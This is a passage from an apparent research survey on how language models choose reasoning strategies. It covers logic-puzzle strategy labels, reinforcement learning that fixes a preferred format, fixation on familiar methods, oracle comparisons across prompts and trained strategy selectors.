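Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, gave twelve logic problems about colored marbles in a box to five open models from 2023. In one problem, there is a blue marble if and only if there is a white one, either a white or a red one but not both, and a red one if and only if there is a pink one. The model had to judge whether a blue marble implies a pink one, which it doesn't. The prompt included "Let's think step by step"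 but no exemplars, and each model answered every problem five times. Two annotators labeled the strategies in all 300 responses and agreed almost perfectly.

They found the same strategies that Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues later put into prompts, plus a symbolic strategy, in which the model translates the problem into logical notation or draws up a truth table. A response could contain several strategies or none. The table leaves out the concatenation strategy, which was rare.

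| Model (% of responses) | Supposition following | Chain construction | Compound | Symbolic | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 60.0 | 18.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.3 | 36.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 45.0 | 50.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 31.7 |

Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct are both based on Mistral-7B, so their different preferences probably come from later training. The Llama 2 models rarely used the compound strategy at any size. But some differences are too small to count as preferences. Llama 2 70B used chain construction in 30 of its 60 responses and supposition following in 27, and it sometimes switched between the two across runs on the same problem.

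Mistral-7B-Instruct used supposition following as much as any other strategy, even though it often made errors with it and reasoned more soundly with its other main strategies. This is hard to explain if models choose strategies by weighing benefits and drawbacks. The model may have used supposition following on harder problems, but twelve problems are too few to check. All five models also did little better than guessing, so the results at best show which strategies models use when they can barely do the task.

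Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, gave GSM8K problems to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model, without prescribing a format. The model labeled its steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on in 64.5% of responses. The other responses used separate paragraphs (11.2%), separate lines (9.2%), a single block of text (8.9%) or numbered lists (6.2%). The prompt included "Think step by step", which may have encouraged the labels.

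This is a preference for a surface format, not for a step template. Sun and colleagues also found that the layout had little to do with how the model tracked its progress. They trained simple classifiers only on solutions with prescribed labels to identify which step the model had reached from its hidden states. At the best layer, the classifiers were still over 84% accurate on solutions without such labels.

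A more basic question is whether a model writes any steps by default. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 Large that had not been trained to follow instructions, giving it only a question followed by "A:". With greedy decoding, the model usually answered immediately. When they instead started a separate answer from each of the ten most likely first tokens and continued each one greedily, some of the answers contained written reasoning.

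In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer buys 16. The most likely answer was $60. An answer that began with "We" went on to calculate the full price of 16 glasses, subtract the discount on eight of them, and reach the correct $64. To find such answers automatically, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in each final answer as

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₂),

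where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely token at each position. The score was 0.029 for $60 and 0.994 for $64. The table compares ways of picking one of the ten answers. In the year task, the model has to say whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

| Answer used (PaLM 2 Large, accuracy in %) | 100 GSM8K problems | Even or odd year |
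|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44 | 57 |
| Most probable of ten | 37 | 55 |
| Most probable of ten, adjusted for length | 51 | 57 |
| Most confident of ten | 72 | 95 |

The model therefore had a much better method available but didn't use it by default. Wang and Zhou suggest that it had seen mostly simple questions in training, which are normally answered immediately. They didn't examine the training data, but their explanation fits the view that models repeat the most common procedure. Weighing effort against benefit would be difficult here anyway, because the confidence score is available only after the model has written an answer. By then it may be too late to switch methods. On one problem, after the model started its answer with the token "5", branching at later tokens rarely produced a correct solution.

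Further training has largely removed this default from current models, but it can also favor one way of reasoning over another.

### How training fixes a preference

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model attempts many problems, a program rewards the attempts that reach correct answers, and the training makes similar attempts more likely. Tracing where a model's preferences come from is difficult because most developers don't publish the data they used before this stage.

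Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. Their data included three sets of math problems with solutions in recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. After this training, the models used a mixture of formats. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems then made them settle on one, often within a single pass through the problems.

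In most runs, the winner was the format with the highest accuracy at the start, but there were exceptions:

- A 150-million-parameter model saw TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. It first wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using TinyGSM.
- When the model saw OpenMathInstruct1 eight times, it started with a similar mixture and was again more accurate with TinyGSM. This time it settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and its final accuracy was lower.
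- A 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections settled on ordinary language, although this was its rarest format at first and TinyGSM was more accurate.

The models didn't always choose the most common format, or the most accurate one. The 1-billion-parameter model's choice wasn't necessarily bad, since that model ended up more accurate than the smaller one trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model can reason better in ordinary language, while a small one relies on the simpler code format.

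The 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections became more accurate on a single attempt as it settled on one format, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly by the end of training. This fall is consistent with the model losing alternatives that had worked on some problems.

During reinforcement learning, a model tries different methods on thousands of problems, and training strengthens those that earn rewards. Afterwards, the model can repeat a strengthened method without weighing it against others. A default that suits the task therefore isn't evidence that the model compared methods when it saw the question.

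Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found a strong default in larger models. Several Qwen models often wrote Python programs to solve math problems, although they couldn't run the programs and had to make up the output. The table shows how often four models did this on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, before reinforcement learning.

| Model (MATH-500, in %) | Solutions with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
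|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, the paper gives 28.0% in the text and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% fits the model's overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT nearly always used code, although they were less accurate with it than without it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they weighed costs against benefits. The comparison is not quite fair, because they solved only 39 and 10 problems without code, and these may have been easier. Training provides stronger evidence that Qwen2.5-7B had been choosing the less accurate method. When rewards steered it away from code, its accuracy rose by 30.6 points on average, and 94% of the gain came from problems on which it switched from code to ordinary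 language. Training may also have improved its reasoning in ordinary language, so some of that gain may not have been available beforehand.

Training can strengthen a model's default even when the rewards contain no information. When Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards at random, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The random rewards also raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to as much as 95.6%. They trace this to the training algorithm, which limits how much each update can change the model's probabilities, and show that this limit can amplify behavior that was already common. Without the limit, random rewards no longer consistently improved accuracy. With rewards for correct answers, the use of code rose at first but then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

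Code can't account for the whole improvement. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any solution with code, rewarding particular wrong answers still improved accuracy on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate shortcuts to memorized answers. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the known contamination of Qwen2.5-Math's training data is limited to evaluation sets, including MATH-500. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, training without the correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The evidence that training increased the use of code is therefore stronger than the evidence that code caused the gains.

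### Familiar wording and unsuitable methods

Researchers can separate surface cues from a problem's structure by changing one and keeping the other. Shao and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they changed only the numbers in well-known problems, the model still answered correctly. When they retold a problem as a different story, it stopped using code. The underlying math was the same, so the wording must have affected the choice of method, though they give only a few examples and don't report how often this happened. They suspect that the model had seen many similar problems with solutions in code. If so, both training frequency and surface cues affected the choice, because familiar wording prompted the model to use the method that usually accompanied it.

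*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised this model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. The prompt may have changed the model's method or something simpler, such as how it presents its answers.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made the opposite change, keeping the wording nearly the same and altering what the problem required. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote two variants of each, a simple one that the original method could solve and a hard one that needed a different, more difficult method. The table shows results for five of the 18 models they tested, all without exemplars.

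| Model (accuracy in %) | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The errors on the hard variants are better evidence of fixation on familiar methods than the drop in accuracy, which also reflects the greater difficulty of these problems. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, and the model must find the probability that three people chosen at random sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must then sit between the other two, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the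 two conditions as the same and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimate that such carryover caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The true shares could be much higher or lower because the sample is so small. The models were using a familiar method, or assuming a familiar condition, without checking that it still applied. They weren't reciting stored solutions word for word, since the researchers found only one pair of problems with identical output.

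Fixation was also inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the seating problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and only 30% of its failures came from reverting to the original condition. A cue seems to make the model more likely to use a method without forcing it to.

An exemplar can strengthen the cue. When Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, nearly all the models did better on the simple variant. On the hard variant, the large commercial models solved 24% to 40% of the problems they had previously got wrong, but failed on many they had solved before. For most models, the net gain was less than 5 points.

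### Switching methods as problems grow

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) provides the best evidence that models adapt their method to the amount of work. The model sees a series of trials, each listing the values (0 or 1) of several variables and an outcome. It has to find the two variables that determine the outcome through a given rule.

Suppose the rule is AND, so the outcome is 1 only if both variables are 1.

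| Trial | A | B | C | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model could test one pair at a time, which Hu and colleagues call permutation. A and B pass trial 1 but fail trial 2, A and C fail trial 1, and A and D pass both. Permutation requires little memory because the model considers only one pair at once. With elimination, the model goes through the trials instead. Trial 1 rules out C and trial 2 rules out B, which leaves A and D. This can be much faster, but the model has to keep track of every remaining possibility.

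The 3,000 generated problems had 3 to 16 variables (3 to 120 possible pairs) and ten different rules. The models were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B, one trained to think at length and one not. Another language model, Kimi K2, classified each response as permutation, elimination or invalid. Its labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 100 responses.

With three variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of variables grew, they moved towards elimination, except when the rule was XOR (the outcome is 1 if the variables differ) or its opposite, XNOR. For these two rules, the DeepSeek models used elimination less than for other rules, and the Qwen models almost never used it.

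Hu and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds that a response uses elimination:

log(odds) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ log C(*N*, 2) + *β*₂*T* + *β*₃*T* log C(*N*, 2),

where *N* is the number of variables, C(*N*, 2) the number of possible pairs and *T* the number of trials. They centered the pair and trial terms on their averages before fitting. The estimate for *β*₁ was 1.02 and for *β*₂ −0.15. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the number of pairs roughly doubled the odds of elimination at an average number of trials, while each extra trial lowered the odds by about 14% at an average number of pairs.

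They interpret this as a trade-off in which elimination takes more memory, so it is worthwhile only when there are many pairs to rule out and few trials to do it in. They conclude that efficient use of limited resources can emerge without a reward for saving effort, since the models received none in this task.

The regression is stronger evidence for the switch than for this explanation of it. It doesn't measure how much effort either method takes or how often it succeeds, and most of its predictive power comes from the number of pairs. On a scale where 0 means no better than always predicting the average, its fit was 0.160 with all the terms and 0.147 with the number of pairs alone. A measure of how much information the trials provided relative to the number of pairs reached only 0.032. The number of variables is visible in the prompt, so a model could choose elimination whenever the list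 is long, without estimating the effort involved.

The results for XOR seem more like calculation, because the problem's size stays the same and only the rule changes. According to Hu and colleagues, XOR trials rule out too few pairs to make elimination worthwhile. This is true compared with the best AND trials. If 8 of 16 variables are 1 and the outcome is 1, an AND trial leaves 28 of the 120 pairs, whereas an XOR trial leaves 64. But if the outcome is 0, the AND trial leaves 92 pairs and the XOR trial 56. If every pair is equally likely to be correct, an average of about 77 pairs remain after an AND trial and 60 after an XOR trial, so XOR trials rule out more.

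AND has a different advantage because an outcome of 1 rules out individual variables, so the model can keep a short list of variables instead of a long list of pairs. Effort could still explain the model's choice of template if it includes this bookkeeping. However, the names of the rules could also be cues, since people rarely solve XOR puzzles by crossing out variables one by one.

To test whether a model calculates how much work each method takes or responds to a learned cue, an experiment would have to change the amount of work and keep the cue. For example, a prompt could list 16 variables but state at the outset that 12 of them are irrelevant. A model that compares the work involved should go back to testing pairs, while one that responds to long lists should continue to eliminate. It is also unclear whether switching methods improved accuracy. Hu and colleagues compare accuracy between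 rules and models but not between the two methods, and DeepSeek-R1 was nearly perfect throughout.

Part of the trend could also be artificial if the judge tended to mislabel long responses as elimination, because responses got longer as variables were added. This seems unlikely to explain the whole trend, since XOR and XNOR produced the longest responses and the least elimination. The results at least rule out the simplest version of the frequency explanation, in which a model always uses one default procedure for a task.

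### Choosing the next step

A model can still fail when it uses a suitable template. In Mondorf and Plank's test, some attempts at supposition following failed because the model made an assumption about a marble that had nothing to do with the conclusion, so its deductions could all be correct and still not help.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) measured this kind of error in GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI models available in 2022. Each problem gives the model a small hierarchy of categories and a statement to judge true or false. For example, the model might be told that Fae is a cat, all cats are carnivores, all carnivores are mammals and no carnivore is herbivorous. To show that Fae is not herbivorous, it has to derive that Fae is a carnivore and then apply the rule that no carnivore is herbivorous. It could also derive that Fae is a mammal, which is valid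 but doesn't help reach the answer.

Exemplars in the prompt showed what a proof should look like, so the models didn't have to choose the template. A program translated each sentence the models wrote into formal logic, then checked whether it followed from earlier sentences and whether it belonged to the correct proof. The models were good at producing valid steps, even about invented categories. But when several valid steps were available, they sometimes picked one outside the correct proof, and then often failed to return to it.

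The models went wrong much less often when the categories matched the real world, which suggests that knowledge from training guided the choice. Saparov and He also tried exemplars that demonstrated a depth-first search, but the models still had difficulty searching systematically.

Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, identified one cue that misleads models. They added an irrelevant statement to arithmetic problems and counted how often the model used it in its solution. In some problems, the statement shared a name with the question. For example, if the question was how many apples Judy has, the statement might be about Judy's mother. All the prompts included four exemplars.

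| Problems in which the model used the irrelevant statement (%) | GSM8K, no shared name | GSM8K, shared name | Artificial, no shared name | Artificial, shared name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 18.4 | 57.9 | 10.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.2 | 69.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.5 | 67.1 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 21.1 | 35.5 | 0.0 | 0.01 |

On GSM8K, the shared name misled every model more often. On the artificial problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo relied on position rather than the name, using the irrelevant statement 49% of the time when it came first. GPT-4 almost never used it there, so reliance on these cues varied with both the model and the type of problem.

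A second experiment tested whether the cues matter more early in a solution. Aoki and colleagues wrote artificial five-step problems and gave the models a correct partial solution to continue. At each point, the models could choose the right statement or a misleading one that also followed from the previous step. They chose the misleading statement more often when they were further from the answer, and the trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can look only a few steps ahead, and fall back on superficial cues when the answer is further away.

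The design allows another explanation. Every problem had five steps, so a model that was closer to the answer also had more correct steps in its context. These steps could have worked like additional exemplars and shown it which kind of statement to pick. Problems of different lengths would separate the two explanations, because a model could then be equally far from the answer after one correct step or after four.

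## How far the model's choice falls short of the best available

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model from 2024, solved 47% of one set of logic puzzles when it chose its own strategy. When researchers prompted it with four strategies in turn, at least one led to the right answer on 83% of the puzzles. This gap probably overstates the loss from choosing badly, because four attempts usually solve more problems than one even if all four use the same prompt. In comparisons that allow for this, the benefit of trying different strategies ranged from none on a standard math benchmark to a doubling of the success rate on very hard problems.

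### Four strategies on two kinds of puzzle

The 83% comes from Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, who tested the four strategies described earlier on two benchmarks. TruthQuest has 2,400 puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, each with three to six characters. ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in each house in a row and which pet they own. The researchers tested Phi-4 on both benchmarks. They also tested R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on TruthQuest, but used Qwen3-8B instead on ZebraLogic, where R1-Distill got only about 15% right.

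To check whether the models used the strategy in the prompt, the researchers labeled 100 TruthQuest answers for each prompt. When the prompt gave no strategy, an answer could count towards several strategies.

| Answers that used the strategy (%) | Phi-4, when told to | Phi-4, free choice | R1-Distill, when told to | R1-Distill, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 99 | 88 | 81 | 64 |
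| Chain construction | 61 | 12 | 53 | 11 |
| Compound | 81 | 12 | 78 | 34 |
| Concatenation | 55 | 17 | 32 | 2 |

Both models strongly preferred supposition following, and the prompts only sometimes moved them away from it. With the concatenation prompt, R1-Distill used concatenation in fewer than a third of its answers. The accuracy scores are therefore a better comparison of the four instructions than of the four strategies.

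| Prompt or method (accuracy in %) | Phi-4, TruthQuest | R1-Distill, TruthQuest | Phi-4, ZebraLogic | Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 47.2 | 63.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Chain construction | 49.0 | 62.5 | 25.1 | 32.0 |
| Concatenation | 47.4 | 63.0 | 25.2 | 31.9 |
| Compound | 47.1 | 61.4 | 27.0 | 31.0 |
| Supposition following | 45.1 | 62.7 | 26.6 | 31.3 |
| Majority vote | 54.9 | 68.4 | 27.9 | 32.0 |
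| Verifier | 46.9 | 74.1 | 28.2 | 33.4 |
| Vote, ties broken by probability | 57.3 | 69.7 | 28.2 | 32.9 |
| Per-problem oracle | 82.9 | 90.1 | 37.7 | 36.4 |

Average accuracy hardly depended on the prompt. The standard error is about 1 point on TruthQuest and 1.4 points on ZebraLogic, so most of the differences between the first five rows could be due to chance. On ZebraLogic, the strategy prompts did worst on puzzles with more than 16 clues, possibly because the answers reached a token limit.

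The oracle scores are far higher, at least on TruthQuest. The paper reports a gap of up to 40 points between the oracle and any single strategy, but the largest gap in its table is 38 points when the oracle is compared with the worst prompt and 34 when compared with the best.

The models did no better when they chose a strategy freely than when one was imposed, and Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues conclude from this that the models couldn't pick the best strategy. But the same result would appear if all four strategies worked about equally well on any given puzzle, because the choice would then barely affect accuracy.

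### What four attempts would achieve anyway

Part of the oracle's score could be luck, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6. If Phi-4 had a 47% chance of solving each TruthQuest puzzle whichever strategy it used, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed on 92% of the puzzles (1 − 0.53⁴), which is higher than the oracle's 82.9%.

However, some puzzles are harder than others. If Phi-4 always solved the same 47% and always failed on the rest, its score after four attempts would still be 47%. The true score for four attempts with one prompt must therefore be between 47% and 92%, and the oracle score falls within that range.

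The paper's results by puzzle size narrow this down a little. The last column below is calculated from Phi-4's accuracy with each of the four strategies, assuming that puzzles with the same number of characters are equally hard and that the attempts are independent.

| Characters in the puzzle (Phi-4, in %) | Best single prompt | Oracle | Four independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 91.8 | 98.1 |
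| 4 | 50.5 | 87.3 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 44.7 | 78.5 | 88.4 |
| 6 | 36.3 | 73.8 | 81.5 |

The oracle falls short of the calculated figure at every size, so luck alone could account for the gap. This doesn't prove that the strategies were useless, because puzzles of the same size vary in difficulty.

Differences in puzzle difficulty also explain why the oracle scored only 4.4 points higher than the best single prompt on ZebraLogic. With every prompt, Qwen3-8B solved over 90% of the easy puzzles and under 10% of the hard ones, so there were few puzzles where another attempt could change the outcome.

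The missing control would give the model four attempts with one prompt and count the puzzles it solves at least once. In a side analysis of the model's confidence, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues sampled four answers per question using the prompt without a strategy, but their tables don't include this count.

### Choosing an answer without knowing which is right

An oracle needs the answer key, so the researchers combined the answers from the four strategy prompts to see how much of its advantage a real system could get. A majority vote raised Phi-4's accuracy on TruthQuest to 54.9%, and breaking ties with the model's own token probabilities raised it to 57.3%.

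The verifier, R1-Distill, read each solution in pieces of about 100 words and judged after each piece whether the reasoning was correct so far. The system then chose the solution with the highest average probability of a "Yes". This raised accuracy on R1-Distill's own solutions from 63.4% to 74.1%. On Phi-4's solutions to the same puzzles, accuracy was 46.9%, lower than with the best single prompt, so the paper's claim that its selection methods consistently outperform every individual prompt is wrong.

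These methods pick an answer after the model has tried every strategy, so they don't show that the best strategy can be predicted from the question. Voting also helps when all the answers come from one prompt, because it averages out some of the random errors. Without a comparison to single-prompt voting, the gain of 8 to 11 points on TruthQuest can't be credited to the variety of strategies.

### Equal attempts with one prompt or many

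Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, ran the comparison that the logic study lacks. They started with GuidedSampling, an earlier method in which one model suggests a concept, such as a theorem, and another model uses it to solve the problem. They tested all 25 pairings of five Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MATH-500. Each pairing made 100 attempts per problem, and so did the solving model without concepts. The score was the estimated share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts.

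The original comparison had held back the model without concepts by letting it choose only among the most likely tokens that together made up half the probability. When Labiad and colleagues relaxed this limit for both methods, the benefit disappeared, and adding concepts changed the score by between −2.2 and +0.1 points. Too little variety in the concepts can't fully explain this result. The Qwen models generated only one or two concepts per problem on average, but Llama 3.2 3B generated more than three and still scored 1.4 points lower with them.

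The result was different with harder problems and more hints. Labiad and colleagues collected 1,000 problems that Qwen2.5-32B failed to solve in 128 attempts, then had a 7-billion-parameter model write up to ten specific hints for each. They also trained this smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its hints led the larger model to correct answers. They kept the total number of attempts the same with and without hints.

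| Prompts (Qwen2.5-32B, problems solved in %) | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.2 | 19.0 |
| Ten general hints, such as to split the problem up | 0.3 | 22.6 |
| Specific hints from the untrained 7B model | 0.8 | 28.9 |
| Specific hints from the untrained 32B model | 0.8 | 33.8 |
| Specific hints from the trained 7B model | 2.2 | 39.2 |

The first row shows how much chance can raise an oracle score. The model had failed all 128 attempts at each of these problems, yet it solved 19% of them in another 128 attempts with the same prompt. If the second round had used a different prompt, all those successes would have counted as gains from that prompt in a per-problem oracle score.

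The score rose from 19.0% to 39.2% with 128 attempts allowed in both cases, so luck can't explain the gain. When the researchers gave each problem the trained hints for a different one, the score was 23.9%, about the same as with general hints. About 15 of the 20 points gained therefore depended on the hints fitting the problem. Only 0.44% of the hints contained the final answer.

This is the best evidence here that matching a method to a problem can help, but most of the benefit seems to come from trying several approaches rather than finding the right one. When Labiad and colleagues divided the 128 attempts among ten hints instead of using one hint for all of them, the score rose from 22.7% to 39.8%, while accuracy on a single attempt barely changed. A score over 128 attempts is also useful only if there is a way to identify the correct answer among them. The hints suggest an approach,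 such as drawing a tree diagram, but don't specify what each step should record, so they are closer to reasoning strategies than to step templates.

For each problem, training required 1,024 solutions from the large model and a check of each answer. At about 413 seconds per step, the 200 training steps would take about 23 hours. But once trained, the model can write all the hints for a problem with less than a quarter of the computation needed for one solution.

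The trained hints also transferred to Llama-3.3-70B, a model from another family that was not used in the training. On the same 1,000 problems, they raised its score over 128 attempts from 26.2% to 34.3%. On a second set of hard problems, the gain was only 1.5 points, and accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly.

There is little evidence of a similar gain for stronger models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude models on 80 math problems with two prompts. One asked for a single solution. The other asked for several strategies, and a problem counted as solved if any of them gave the right answer. Even so, the second prompt brought no reliable gain. The difference was not statistically significant for three of the models, and Claude did worse with the second prompt, solving eight problems only with the first and one only with the second (*p* = 0.039). With four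 models tested, one such result could easily be chance. Each model wrote all its strategies in one response, which is different from making several separate attempts.

### Why the best prompt depends on the number of samples

The ranking of prompts can change when a system samples many answers and takes a majority vote. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, compared eight prompting methods on six small or inexpensive models from 2024, including Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini. The six benchmarks covered math and high-school science. Besides the bare question and "Let's think step by step", the methods included:

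- least-to-most prompting, which breaks the question into smaller ones;
- step-back prompting, which first states the principles involved;
- analogous prompting, which has the model recall and solve similar problems first;
- self-refinement, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its answer;
- debate between several copies of the model.

Some of the elaborate methods did best with only a few samples, but as the number of samples grew, the plain trigger phrase overtook them in about 80% of the combinations of model and benchmark.

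In one of the paper's examples, the better prompt depends on how many samples are taken. On one question, least-to-most prompting gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. The trigger phrase gives the right answer only 30% of the time, but its errors are spread over several answers, each appearing no more than 20% of the time. Least-to-most prompting is therefore better with one sample, but with enough samples, voting almost always selects its common wrong answer, while voting with the trigger phrase almost always selects the right one.

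In general, voting pushes accuracy on a question towards 100% if the right answer is the single most likely one, and towards zero if a wrong answer is more likely. Liu, Li and colleagues estimated each answer's probability and used this rule to project accuracy with unlimited votes. The trigger phrase ranked first for all six models, but by only 0.1 to 1.0 points over the next-best prompt. Its main advantage is that it does as well as the elaborate prompts with less computation.

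The best fixed prompt can therefore depend on the number of samples. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, least-to-most prompting was best with one sample, the trigger phrase with 3 to 10, and step-back prompting with 20 or more.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using equal numbers of tokens. None of the methods tested, including self-refinement, beat repeated sampling in any of four settings, and in six comparisons they did significantly worse. Methods that generate more text often look better than a single chain of thought only because they use more computation.

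Liu, Li and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B choose among the eight methods for each GSM8K question. It picked the trigger phrase 99.7% of the time, so its accuracy was almost the same as with that phrase alone. When they told it which method was most likely to succeed on each question, a single sample was more accurate than any one method with unlimited votes.

This oracle is more convincing than the one for the logic puzzles because it is based on a method's probability of success rather than on whether one attempt succeeded. It is still biased somewhat upward because researchers estimate those probabilities from a limited number of samples, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

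The paper's most striking gains depend on such hidden information. Its introduction reports that Llama 3 8B improved from 15.2% to 61.0% on MATH-500 with ten samples, but the researchers had to tell the system which method to use and which questions were too hard to benefit from voting. When the model judged difficulty itself, it rated most questions easy, and accuracy hardly changed.

### Training a model to choose

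If models choose poorly when asked, training might teach them to choose better. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *StyleBench* with Qwen-7B-Instruct and five prompted styles. The model writes out full steps in Chain of Thought, keeps them short in Chain of Draft, and uses symbols and shorthand in Sketch of Thought. In Tree of Thought, it simulates three experts working together, and in Algorithm of Thought, it reasons forwards and then checks backwards from the answer.

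They trained two selectors. One learned from labels that named the style to use on each problem, based on earlier tests of the five styles. The other learned by reinforcement, with the reward

*r* = Acc − *λC* + *γB*,

where Acc measures whether the answer is correct, *C* is its cost in tokens, and *B* is 1 if the answer is correct and the model used a style of its own invention. The constants *λ* and *γ* set the weight of each term. The five tasks included LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension, and Game24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24.

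| Task (Qwen-7B-Instruct, accuracy in %) | Chain of Thought | Best style for the task | Selector trained on labels | Selector trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 24.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.4 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| Game24 | 17.6 | 24.4 | 21.6 | 34.4 |
| LogiQA | 40.0 | 51.8 | 48.5 | 54.2 |
| Average | 50.2 | 55.2 | 53.3 | 58.8 |

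Chain of Draft was the best single style across all tasks, with an average of 54.0%. The selector trained on labels did slightly worse, so a user would have done better to use Chain of Draft for every task. According to Guo and colleagues, the selector had learned only shallow preferences for certain styles.

The selector trained with reinforcement learning scored 4.8 points higher than Chain of Draft. Choosing the best of the five styles for each task would account for only 1.1 of these points. The other 3.7 must come from matching styles to individual problems within a task, from the invented styles, or from better problem solving.

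Over half of those 3.7 points come from Game24, where the selector beat the best listed style by 10 points. In about 12% of its attempts there, it invented a style, such as pairing up numbers to reach a useful target. If nearly all the attempts with invented styles succeeded where the listed styles would have failed, they could explain the whole gain on that task. On the other tasks, it invented styles less than 3% of the time, but the gains were also below 3 points. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from inventing styles and how much from choosing among the listed ones.

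Training may also have made the model better at solving the problems. The paper's equations update only the selector, but in one of its examples the trained model both proposes a new style and follows it. A cleaner experiment would restrict the selector to the five listed styles and compare it with a model that received the same training but always used Chain of Draft.

Two of the paper's scores also appear to conflict. According to its text, medium-sized models reached only slightly above 6% on CommonsenseQA with their best style, Sketch of Thought. One of the four models in this group is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in the table of selectors, Qwen-7B-Instruct scores 73.0% with the same style. If these are the same model, the group's average would be at least 18% even if the other three got every question wrong.

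Faulty marking could have caused the mismatch. The sample prompts for CommonsenseQA call for a "numerical answer", although the options are labeled with letters, so a marking program that looked for the letter might have rejected correct responses. The scores in the selector table look more plausible, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't give the number of test problems behind the table, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the smaller gains.

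### Choosing how long to reason

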